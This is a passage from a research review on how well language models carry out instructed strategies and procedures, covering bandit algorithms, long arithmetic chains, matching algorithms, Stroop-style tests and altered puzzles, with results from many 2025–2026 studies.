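Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to the reward. As a game goes on, the bonuses shrink and UCB nearly always takes the arm with the highest average. Rewarding a model for copying UCB then becomes almost the same as rewarding it for being greedy, which is easier to learn. In these games, UCB took the greedy arm 95.4% of the time, so a player that always did so would agree with UCB on about 95% of the decisions UCB faced. Yet the greedy rule abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its games, so an overall agreement rate would hide the few decisions that matter most.

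#### When is a departure a failure?

The student's success suggests that departing from UCB is not always a bad decision. A greedier rule can do better on average in 300 pulls because it wastes fewer of them on poor arms, though it may be less reliable and would probably lose its advantage in a long enough game. Chen and colleagues' teacher used C = 0.5, which already made it much greedier than standard UCB, where C is about 1.41. The student may have won because even 0.5 led to too much exploration for these games.

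Gemma's case is different because its prompt required it to use UCB. When it pressed a familiar button instead, it failed to follow the instruction, even in a game where that choice turned out well. Whether it was also a bad decision depends on the number of buttons, the noise in the rewards and the number of presses left.

### UCB values ready-made in the prompt

If the calculation were the main obstacle, doing it for the model should remove most of the gap. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *EVOLvE* with Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma models. For each arm, the prompt gave the average reward and the exploration bonus as two separate numbers. To play UCB, the model only had to add them and choose the arm with the largest total.

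Their main measure is the win rate, the share of a model's or method's comparisons with the others in which it earned significantly more. UCB itself scored 90.6%.

| What the prompt contained | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of past pulls and rewards | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Average reward and number of pulls | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Average reward and UCB bonus | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

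The ready-made bonuses were no better than a plain summary. In games with rewards of 0 or 1, Flash chose the best arm only 16.8% of the time over 1,000 pulls even with the bonuses, compared with 65.0% for UCB. If half of these games had 5 arms and half had 20, a random player would choose it 12.5% of the time. The model can't have added each arm's numbers and chosen the largest total in most steps. It may not have disobeyed an instruction, though, because Nie and colleagues describe the numbers as support for the model's decision.

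The ready-made values helped much more in a harder task, recommending films to users with different tastes. In this task, UCB has to fit a statistical model before it can score any film. Giving Pro the values raised its win rate from 7.1% to 64.3%, compared with 96.4% for UCB. Calculation was therefore a large obstacle, but removing it still left Pro well behind UCB.

### Reasoning models and newer results

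Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are old models without the training in long reasoning that is now standard. Such training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on two arms for 300 rounds, without giving them a rule. With their more advanced reasoning modes, the models had about the same regret as UCB, though the two-armed game is an easy test of exploration because the player has only one other arm to try. In the games with four drifting arms, reasoning brought regret closer to the human level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in particular did better than the standard algorithms.

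*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured a similar gap in tool use. It calculated the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly whether it needed a tool but acted wrongly, minus the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. When every task required a tool, the difference was 42.58 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. A difference near zero could mean that both kinds of mismatch were rare or that they were about equally common.

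Two studies from 2026 still found that some models explored poorly, though not all were new models. In *Semantic Bandits*, misleading names for three arms raised the regret of Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, from 0.00 to 0.79 on a normalised scale, and the model tried fewer than two of the arms on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, models chose between two other agents for 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, while the UCB algorithm sampled both and mostly settled on the better one.

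A model can explore too little even when it is willing to try new things. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory and 60 noisy measurements to find the best protein-like sequence. The models ran with little or no reasoning and had no rule to follow. On an artificial problem, two simple programs used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five models made a worse final choice than the programs.

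Opus 4.7 and two older models repeated so many measurements because they ran short of new sequences to propose. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, but a summary of past readings made little difference. A shortage of options doesn't explain Gemma's repeats, since its prompt listed all the buttons. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements and often chose a winner that it had measured only once. "Greedy" is therefore too simple a description of how current models explore.

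None of these newer studies repeats the UCB test, in which a model has to calculate the values and then act on them. A useful repeat would start from histories in which the model has already tried every arm and the arm with the highest average does not have the highest UCB value, as with A and B above. It would also have the model choose from the same histories without the UCB instruction. This would show whether a leading reasoning model still chooses the familiar arm after working out that the rule selects the other.

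## Procedures in which every intermediate step is checked

When Gemma pressed a familiar button instead of the one UCB selected, it may have been following a habit, or it may have lost track of its own numbers. Procedures that leave nothing to decide, such as adding up a list, help to separate these causes because the model has no other strategy to use. A program carries out these procedures perfectly, so the strategy-use gap equals the model's failure rate. Models failed most of the long procedures in these tests, although the best models rarely made a mistake on any single step.

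### How small errors add up

A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. To find the length it can complete with probability s, set p^n = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
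| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the length completed half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the length from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can hide rapid progress for this reason. However, the last column shows that a model that makes one error in a thousand steps can complete only ten steps with 99% reliability.

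The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that a mistake doesn't make later ones more likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Checker Jumping violates the first assumption because models got its "hard steps" wrong more than half the time.

Models also repair some of their mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B carried out long tasks with software tools, and a stronger model judged each step. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs none of its errors completes 69 steps about half the time. If it repaired 19% of them, it would complete about 85 steps half the time, and if it repaired 95%, nearly 1,400.

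### A running total

The remaining assumption, that mistakes don't lead to more mistakes, did not hold in experiments that Sinha and colleagues published in September 2025. In the simplest version of their dictionary task, the model looks up one word per turn and answers with the new running total, without writing out its reasoning.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, so the model must have become less reliable after the first turn.

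Larger models lasted for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly, so size helps with execution as well as knowledge. Combining several answers from the same model did not help as much, which suggests that many of the errors were not random.

Carrying a value forward seems especially fragile. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task with a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the prompt damaged the counter far more than the model's processing of the current item.

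#### Earlier errors cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. This tested whether accuracy depends on the errors in the record and not only on its length.

Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, although this drop almost disappeared in the largest models, those with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a network trained to predict likely text continues a record full of errors by making more of them. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it is strong evidence for the effect because the researchers varied the share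 of errors while keeping the length the same.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate it, so training probably matters. Another possible cause is that the reasoning models drop their earlier reasoning from the context and work on each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning.

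#### Many steps in one answer

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one answer. Sinha and colleagues named many words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words. With reasoning, the results were:

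| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula above to their results. These models date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 can probably add up longer lists. But a model can add up a list in any order and in small groups, which may make this task easier than a procedure where each step needs the previous result.

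In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model executed MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short checksum, through a chain of tool calls with a 196-step transcript. A single wrong bit along the way will almost certainly make the checksum wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, the chance that all n steps are correct is p^n, which suggests that models will fail at long procedures. The paper presents its result as evidence against that pessimism.

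The formula can still hold, because the researchers made each calculation more reliable by repeating it and comparing the answers. If a single answer is right 95% of the time, a model would almost never complete 196 steps. A majority of five independent answers is right 99.9% of the time, so the model would complete all 196 steps in about 80% of runs.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

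Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote out every step of an arithmetic procedure and checked the values that models calculated along the way. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and adds them to get S3. Every later step combines two earlier values. One of their examples starts with 8 and 7:

1. S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
2. S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
3. S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
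4. S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
5. S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

They varied the number of steps from 5 to 95. Separately, they varied the *look-back*, which is how many steps back a new step can take its values from, from one to seven. S2 is always available as well. They tested 15 openly available models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 problems.

Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, so the strategy-use gap grew from 37 to 80 percentage points.

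A longer look-back also lowered accuracy, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. The introduction gives an average drop of 23.85 points, while an appendix table of outputs with visible working shows a drop from 32.4% to 22.1%. A longer look-back makes some steps unnecessary. In the example, no later step uses S6, so a mistake there does not affect the result, whereas with a look-back of one, every step feeds into the next. Models did worse with longer look-backs even though fewer steps mattered, so finding the right earlier value must be difficult for them.

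#### Huge numbers and a confusing prompt

The fall to 20% exaggerates the difficulty of following a long list of steps. Some procedures consist entirely of multiplication, and their results can reach 10^190, but an answer counts as correct only if it matches to three decimal places. On problems where every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell less, from 59.6% with 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% with 85 to 95 steps.

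The prompt also contains contradictory instructions, first to show all steps and then to output only the final answer. Panda and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. The prompt's example of a correctly formatted answer is 42, and Olmo 3 7B answered 42 in one printed response to the problem above. Mistral 7B answered 12, then worked through the steps, correctly reached 8, and gave 12 again. These two models scored about 2% overall, so they lower the average at every length.

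#### What went wrong

Outputs with no readable answer, as opposed to a wrong number, made up 28.8% of failures on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step procedures.

Panda and colleagues also counted the steps that models labelled in their outputs. About 60% of outputs had the right number, 39% had too few and fewer than 2% had too many. Only 37% of the outputs with the right number had every step correct. Labelling too few steps didn't always mean that a model had failed, since gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model overall, often gave its answer without showing any steps.

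They compared each written value with the correct result of applying that step to the model's own earlier values. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. Some were small approximations, especially by Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral. Three other errors (using the wrong value, reversing the order of two values and skipping a step) together rose from 22.5% of first errors with 5 steps to 36.3% with 95 steps. Stopping early was the first error in only about 4% of cases, so models that stopped early had usually made another mistake first.

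The ten models that regularly showed their work completed an average of 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step one. A constant error rate per step would produce nearly the same drop. A model that makes an error on 3.9% of steps would, on average, complete 89% of a 5-step procedure and 25% of a 95-step one before its first error.

So these averages, unlike those in the running-total task, give no sign that models became less reliable as they went along. Most of the ten are reasoning models, which may explain the difference. But the averages combine strong and weak models, which could hide a rising error rate in some of them.

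Checking only final answers would have missed many errors. Seven of the ten models each reached the correct answer despite an incorrect step in 12% to 20% of problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of a set of easier procedures, which had a look-back of one and starting numbers between 0 and 1. Panda and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, for which the gap may be much smaller than the average suggests.

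### Algorithms for sharing and matching

Short procedures can be very easy for current models. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), Claude, GPT and Qwen models had to recommend something to a group whose members had different tastes. One rule for choosing adds up everyone's ratings, and another protects the least satisfied member. When the prompt specified which rule to use, every model chose the correct option on every trial.

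Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models much longer problems in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. Given each person's ranking of the options, a model had to assign houses to people or match two groups with each other. Three standard algorithms solve common versions of these problems:

- **Serial dictatorship:** people take turns to choose their favourite remaining house.
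- **Top trading cycles:** everyone points to the owner of their favourite house. People who form a closed loop swap houses and leave, and the rest repeat the process.
- **Deferred acceptance:** people in one group make offers in order of preference. People in the other group hold on to their best offer so far and reject the rest.

The prompts defined the desired result but did not give the algorithm, so the models could fail at finding or choosing a method as well as at executing it. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

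Both the size of the problem and the algorithm it required strongly predicted failure. With 30 people, most models still did well when the goal was a result that the three standard algorithms produce. But when the goal was to match people with houses or partners so that the total ranking was best, accuracy approached zero for every model except GPT-5.2. Ties and incomplete rankings made little difference as long as the same algorithm worked.

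Hosseini and colleagues conclude that familiarity from training matters more than computational complexity, which is plausible, but they did not vary familiarity separately from the amount of work. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best total ranking, is also in many textbooks. With 30 people, it requires repeated changes to a table of 900 numbers, while serial dictatorship requires 30 choices. The amount of bookkeeping could explain the difference equally well.

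Some failures occurred during execution. When the prompt didn't specify a goal, models usually set out to use the standard algorithm for that type of problem but often failed to carry it out, particularly with 30 people. This evidence depends on another language model having correctly identified the intended algorithm from the written reasoning. The finding fits with an earlier study by two of the same researchers, which traced failures at deferred acceptance to errors that accumulated across steps.

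Other failures came from choosing the wrong algorithm. Top trading cycles guarantees that nobody could get a better house without someone else getting a worse one, but only if people's rankings have no ties. Some models carried out the algorithm correctly on rankings with ties and still got the wrong result.

### A gap without a competing habit

When a model keeps a running total, no obvious habit would lead it to a different total. Its errors therefore show that mistakes in carrying out the steps can by themselves make a model do worse than the strategy it was given allows.

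If a model departed from a dispatching rule on 3.9% of steps, the rate at which the ten models above made arithmetic errors, it would follow the rule through all 51 operations of a typical PDR-Bench instance only 13% of the time. The real rate for dispatching rules could be higher or lower, since comparing processing times is a different task. A wrong choice may also leave the schedule no worse, whereas a wrong number usually spoils an arithmetic result.

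Execution errors are a weaker explanation for Gemma's choices in the bandit games. Errors in tracking the numbers should lead a model to press many different wrong buttons, including untried ones. Gemma's wrong choices were mostly buttons it had already pressed, even when a new one scored higher in its calculations. This suggests a bias toward familiar buttons, whether or not the model would have made the same choices without the instruction.

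### Why time horizons don't measure this

The error rates above may seem inconsistent with the long tasks that AI models now complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software. It uses these times to calculate a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In January, METR (2026) reported that the longest time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended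 tasks, and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

The exact time horizon of any one model is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

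Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't show how faithfully a model follows a procedure. Software tasks usually specify a goal but not a method, so the model can write a program to do the repetitive work, test the result and fix its mistakes. A model that ignores a suggested method still succeeds if its final program works, but a test of strategy use would count that as a failure.

The time a task takes a person is also different from the number of steps it requires. Looking up and adding 2,176 numbers, at five seconds each, would take a person about three hours and require thousands of correct steps in a row. Finding one obscure bug might take just as long but depend on only a few good ideas. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* similarly distinguishes METR's measure of whole tasks from its own measure of errors on trivial steps.

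To measure a time horizon for prescribed procedures, researchers would have to specify the method for each task and count any departure from it as a failure, even when the result was correct. Such horizons could be much shorter than METR's, because a model could no longer make up for a missed step by reaching the goal another way.

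## Instructed strategies against the model's habitual ones

When a model schedules jobs or solves logic puzzles, it usually has a habitual method it can use instead of the instructed one, which it doesn't have when adding up a list. Reliance on habitual methods may explain the results on PDR-Bench and Gemma's preference for familiar buttons, but neither experiment could confirm this.

If a model is reverting to its habitual strategy, its wrong choices should match the choices it makes without the instruction. Errors should also be more common when the instructed and habitual strategies lead to different choices than when they agree, whereas random errors should be about equally common in both cases.

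### Naming a colour and ignoring a word

The Stroop test from psychology measures how well people follow a simple rule that conflicts with a strong habit. A person sees a colour word, such as "red" printed in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour rather than read the word. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models a text version of the test, with a written label in place of the ink.

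| | Correct when word and colour agree | Correct when they differ | Gave the word when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The models' error rate rose from 7.4% to 44.5% when the word and the colour differed, and in about 84% of the errors on those trials the models answered with the word. If there were three colours to choose from, random mistakes would produce the word half the time.

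Reversion would produce this pattern, but so could a model that has no habit and confuses the word with the colour, since the text version writes both down. Hou and colleagues also took the habit from human psychology and did not test for it directly by showing the models the same items without the rule. All but three of the models answered without written reasoning.

A habit can also affect a model without changing its answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used prompts that give familiar words new meanings, and measured how often the usual meaning interfered with the models' output probabilities. It interfered in 92% of cases when the new meaning was arbitrary and in 70% when it was the opposite of the usual one.

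### Labelling the strategy in each answer

The clearest evidence that instructions can change a model's strategy comes from logic puzzles. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, used TruthQuest, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model has to work out who is who from what they say about each other. The prompt asked for one of four strategies:

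- **Supposition following:** assume that one character is truthful, trace the consequences and try the opposite if they lead to a contradiction.
- **Chain construction:** build a series of deductions, each leading to the next.
- **Compound strategy:** derive several intermediate conclusions and combine them.
- **Concatenation:** merge two or more statements into a single conclusion.

The researchers tested Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's answers. They labelled 100 answers to each prompt by hand. The table shows how many answers used each strategy with and without the instruction.

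| Strategy | Phi-4, no instruction | Phi-4, instructed | R1-Distill, no instruction | R1-Distill, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Compound strategy | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

Both models strongly favoured supposition following, and the instructions moved many of their answers away from it. But the labels may overstate the change. The annotation rules give strong weight to words such as "suppose" or "link", so a prompt that introduces those words could change a model's wording more than its reasoning. An answer can also have more than one label, which is why the figures for Phi-4 without an instruction add up to 129%.

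Phi-4 failed to use the requested strategy in only 1% of answers when that strategy was its habitual one, but in 19% to 45% when it wasn't. This would be expected if Phi-4 reverted to its habit, although the other strategies may be harder to follow. Reversion would also mean that Phi-4 mostly used supposition following in the 39 answers where it was told to use chain construction and didn't, but Zhang and colleagues don't report which strategies models used instead.

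#### Following the instruction made little difference to accuracy

Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the TruthQuest puzzles without an instruction and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. The distilled model solved 63.4% without an instruction and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one. On ZebraLogic, where the solver assigns people, pets and other attributes to houses, no strategy improved on the plain prompt for either of the two models tested.

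None of the four strategies was a known best rule, so these figures don't measure a strategy-use gap. They show that a model can follow an instructed strategy without performing better, if that strategy is no better than its own.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models would gain a lot from choosing the right strategy for each puzzle, because at least one of the four prompts led Phi-4 to the right answer on 82.9% of TruthQuest. But four prompts also give the model four attempts. If the attempts were independent and each prompt worked equally well on every puzzle, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. Running the same prompt four times would show how much of the apparent gain comes from repetition.

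### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Models seem much less flexible when a problem closely resembles a famous one. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

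To separate misreading from habit, the researchers calculated accuracy only over answers in which the model had understood the changed condition. Another language model judged whether it had, based on the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with its reasoning mode off and 38.3% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 80.0% to 65.9% with reasoning on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. Misreading therefore can't explain all the errors, unless the judge often assumed that a model understood the condition because it mentioned it.

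Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Limit on reasoning | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| Usual limit | 72.8% | 29.6% |

More reasoning lowered the score on the altered problems, even though they were the easier ones when the model had little time. If they were simply harder, more reasoning should have helped. The margins of error are about seven points, so the small changes in the middle are uncertain, but the overall trend is clear.

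The model's reasoning sometimes treated an odd condition as a typing error, which is often a sensible guess about a real user. The model may therefore have discounted the question's wording rather than lost track of it. Explicitly telling it that the problem contained no such errors raised accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to as much as 42.7%, recovering part of the loss.

#### Riddles without the trick

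*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

Nine models, all without extended reasoning, solved 84.9% of 30 original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer used an inventive interpretation when a literal one would have worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception and usually switched to literal reasoning when it should have.

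A memory test links these errors to training. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning would have lowered both scores, so this is strong evidence that learned answers interfere with solving new problems. However, the prompt didn't tell the models which strategy to use, so they weren't disobeying an instruction.

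Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, also found that models repeated memorised solutions to the original puzzles when tested on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. But failure rates on such collections can be misleading. Contributors to the altered puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were instructed to check that large models still give the old solution. Choosing puzzles that models are known to get wrong means the collection can't show how often they fail on altered puzzles in general.

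### When the car wash is close

A habit can also come from a general rule of thumb rather than one famous problem. Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away has to drive, because the car must be there, even though a short distance usually favours walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether to walk or drive in this case, and all six preferred walking in every wording of the question.

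They measured each model's preference as

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

They then replaced the distance or the goal in the question and measured how much the score changed. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal.

The exact ratios are unreliable because they divide by the effect of the goal, which was often close to zero. A better comparison varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As the distance grew, the preference for walking faded in much the same way for a trip to the car wash as for a trip to a coffee shop, although only the coffee shop can be visited without a car.

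This experiment tests whether models can infer an unstated constraint, that the car must be present. The prompt contained no strategy for them to ignore. In a benchmark of 500 similar questions, a small hint, such as emphasising "my car", raised average accuracy across 14 models from 59.2% to 74.5%. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly all ten times.

The benchmark results also suggest that models do not always follow the surface cue. Li and colleagues removed the constraint from some questions, for example by having the person buy a gift card at the car wash. Following the cue then gives an acceptable answer, but 12 of the 14 models did worse than on the original questions. Many of their correct answers to the originals may have come from a habit of choosing the more cautious option.

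The closest thing to a supplied strategy was an instruction to list the necessary conditions before answering. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual attempts from 81.7% to 88.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3% to 79.3%, but didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started at 86.0%.

### How training could create the habit

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so its first words may commit it to a way of reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training data mixed short, direct solutions with long ones that go back and check earlier steps.

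Starting an answer with "Okay" led the models to reason at length and check their work, while "To" led to shorter, more direct answers. On arithmetic in base 7, the models usually took the direct approach, and forcing them to start with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. When asked for capital cities, they tended to reason at length but did better with a short answer.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to *forks* in the training data, points where several continuations are reasonable and the text doesn't explain why the writer chose one. In a controlled test, they trained models on chains of equations in which two branches leave the starting variable and only one reaches the target. The models became very confident in their choice of branch, even when it was wrong. Adding a short reason at each fork kept the models from losing the alternatives.

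Nguyen and colleagues could also recover some lost alternatives without retraining, by making the model start from different likely first words. So a model may still be able to use a strategy that it rarely begins. An instruction could fail because the model starts its answer in the usual way and continues from there. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test instructions, but one could do so by putting a rule in the prompt and beginning the model's answer with the first few words of applying that rule.

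#### Learning which strategy goes with which problem

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to connect a type of problem with a strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic problems with renamed numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, so working forward suits them. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, so working backward is the better fit.

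A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on worked examples of one or both strategies, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies in the examples | Stage | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Before reinforcement learning | 97.1% | 10.7% |
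| Forward | After | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Before | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| Backward | After | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Before | 64.3% | 27.1% |
| Both | After | 97.1% | 94.1% |

At first, the model that had seen both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem, and then it got better at carrying out the strategy. A model that had seen only one strategy never discovered the other.

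Training on easier problems, with two to five operations, helps separate these changes. After this training, the model with both strategies found the starting number in only 32.2% of the longer problems. The model that always worked backward had scored only 38.9% before reinforcement learning, so choosing the right strategy could not help much while execution was still weak.

The learned connection was useful here, but it would select the wrong strategy on a problem that only looks familiar. This may be why Qwen3-32B did worse on altered puzzles with its reasoning mode on, although Jang and colleagues did not identify which part of the training was responsible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test whether an instruction can override the connection. A simple test would be to tell their trained model to work backward on a problem that suits working forward.

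### Strategies that suit people

A model may also do badly with a strategy because the strategy isn't detailed enough. In geometry, people often add a line to a figure to reveal similar triangles, while models more often assign coordinates to the figure and solve equations. A model told to add a line still has to work out which line to add.

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes how often a strategy appears in correct solutions from its *executability*, the probability that a given model solves the problem when the prompt suggests that strategy. Liang, Sun and colleagues extracted strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 problems and gave small reasoning models one strategy at a time.

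How often a strategy appeared was a poor guide to how well it worked as a hint. Case analysis and coordinates often worked better as hints when taken from a model's solution, while similar triangles and prime factorisation worked better when taken from a person's, even though models used these two strategies less.

Overall, human strategies worked about as well as model strategies. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, each attempted five times, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% without hints, 69.3% with hints from model solutions and 70.7% with hints from human solutions. The two kinds of hints differed by only two correct answers out of 150. Choosing hints by their predicted executability raised the score to 74.0%. The mismatch between frequency and executability was smaller in stronger models but still present in GPT-5.1.

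This explanation fits broad mathematical advice better than it fits a dispatching rule, which specifies exactly what to compare at each decision. Executability also measures success whether or not the model uses the hint. A low score could mean that the model ignored the strategy, applied it badly or applied it correctly without benefit.

### Telling reversion from a slip

To separate execution errors from reversion to a habitual strategy, Liang and colleagues had a language model sort solutions by whether the suggested strategy was executed correctly, attempted with errors, only mentioned or not used at all. An attempt with errors is an execution error. A solution that doesn't use the suggested strategy may show reversion, but only if the model used its habitual strategy instead.

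Written reasoning can narrow down where the failure occurred. For prompts with conflicting instructions, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model misses an instruction in its reasoning, resolves the conflict wrongly, or reaches the right decision but doesn't carry it out in its response. Even the last kind of failure isn't necessarily reversion, because the response might be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's habits.

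Hou et al. and Fascendini et al. checked whether wrong answers had the form that a habit would produce. Krishnamurthy et al. separated the choice of strategy from its execution, but gave the model no instruction about which strategy to use. Zhang et al. labelled the model's strategies with and without an instruction, which is the right comparison for testing whether a model reverts to its habitual strategy. They would only need to add which strategy the model used each time it failed to follow the instruction.

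## Planning inside the network, without written reasoning

Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to label the strategy it used. A model that must answer immediately leaves no such record, and any planning has to happen in its internal computation before its first word. If it fails, it may never have learned the right strategy, or it may be unable to carry it out internally.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a simple path-finding puzzle. They found that models could carry out a strategy on longer puzzles than the ones they could learn it from.

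### One pass through the layers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. The first layer receives a list of numbers for each token in the text. Each layer moves information between tokens and transforms it, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. Running the text through all the layers once is called a *forward pass*.

A layer can only use what the layers below it have computed. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, and each layer does one step, a network with eight layers can do at most eight steps before it has to answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that generating m tokens takes m forward passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

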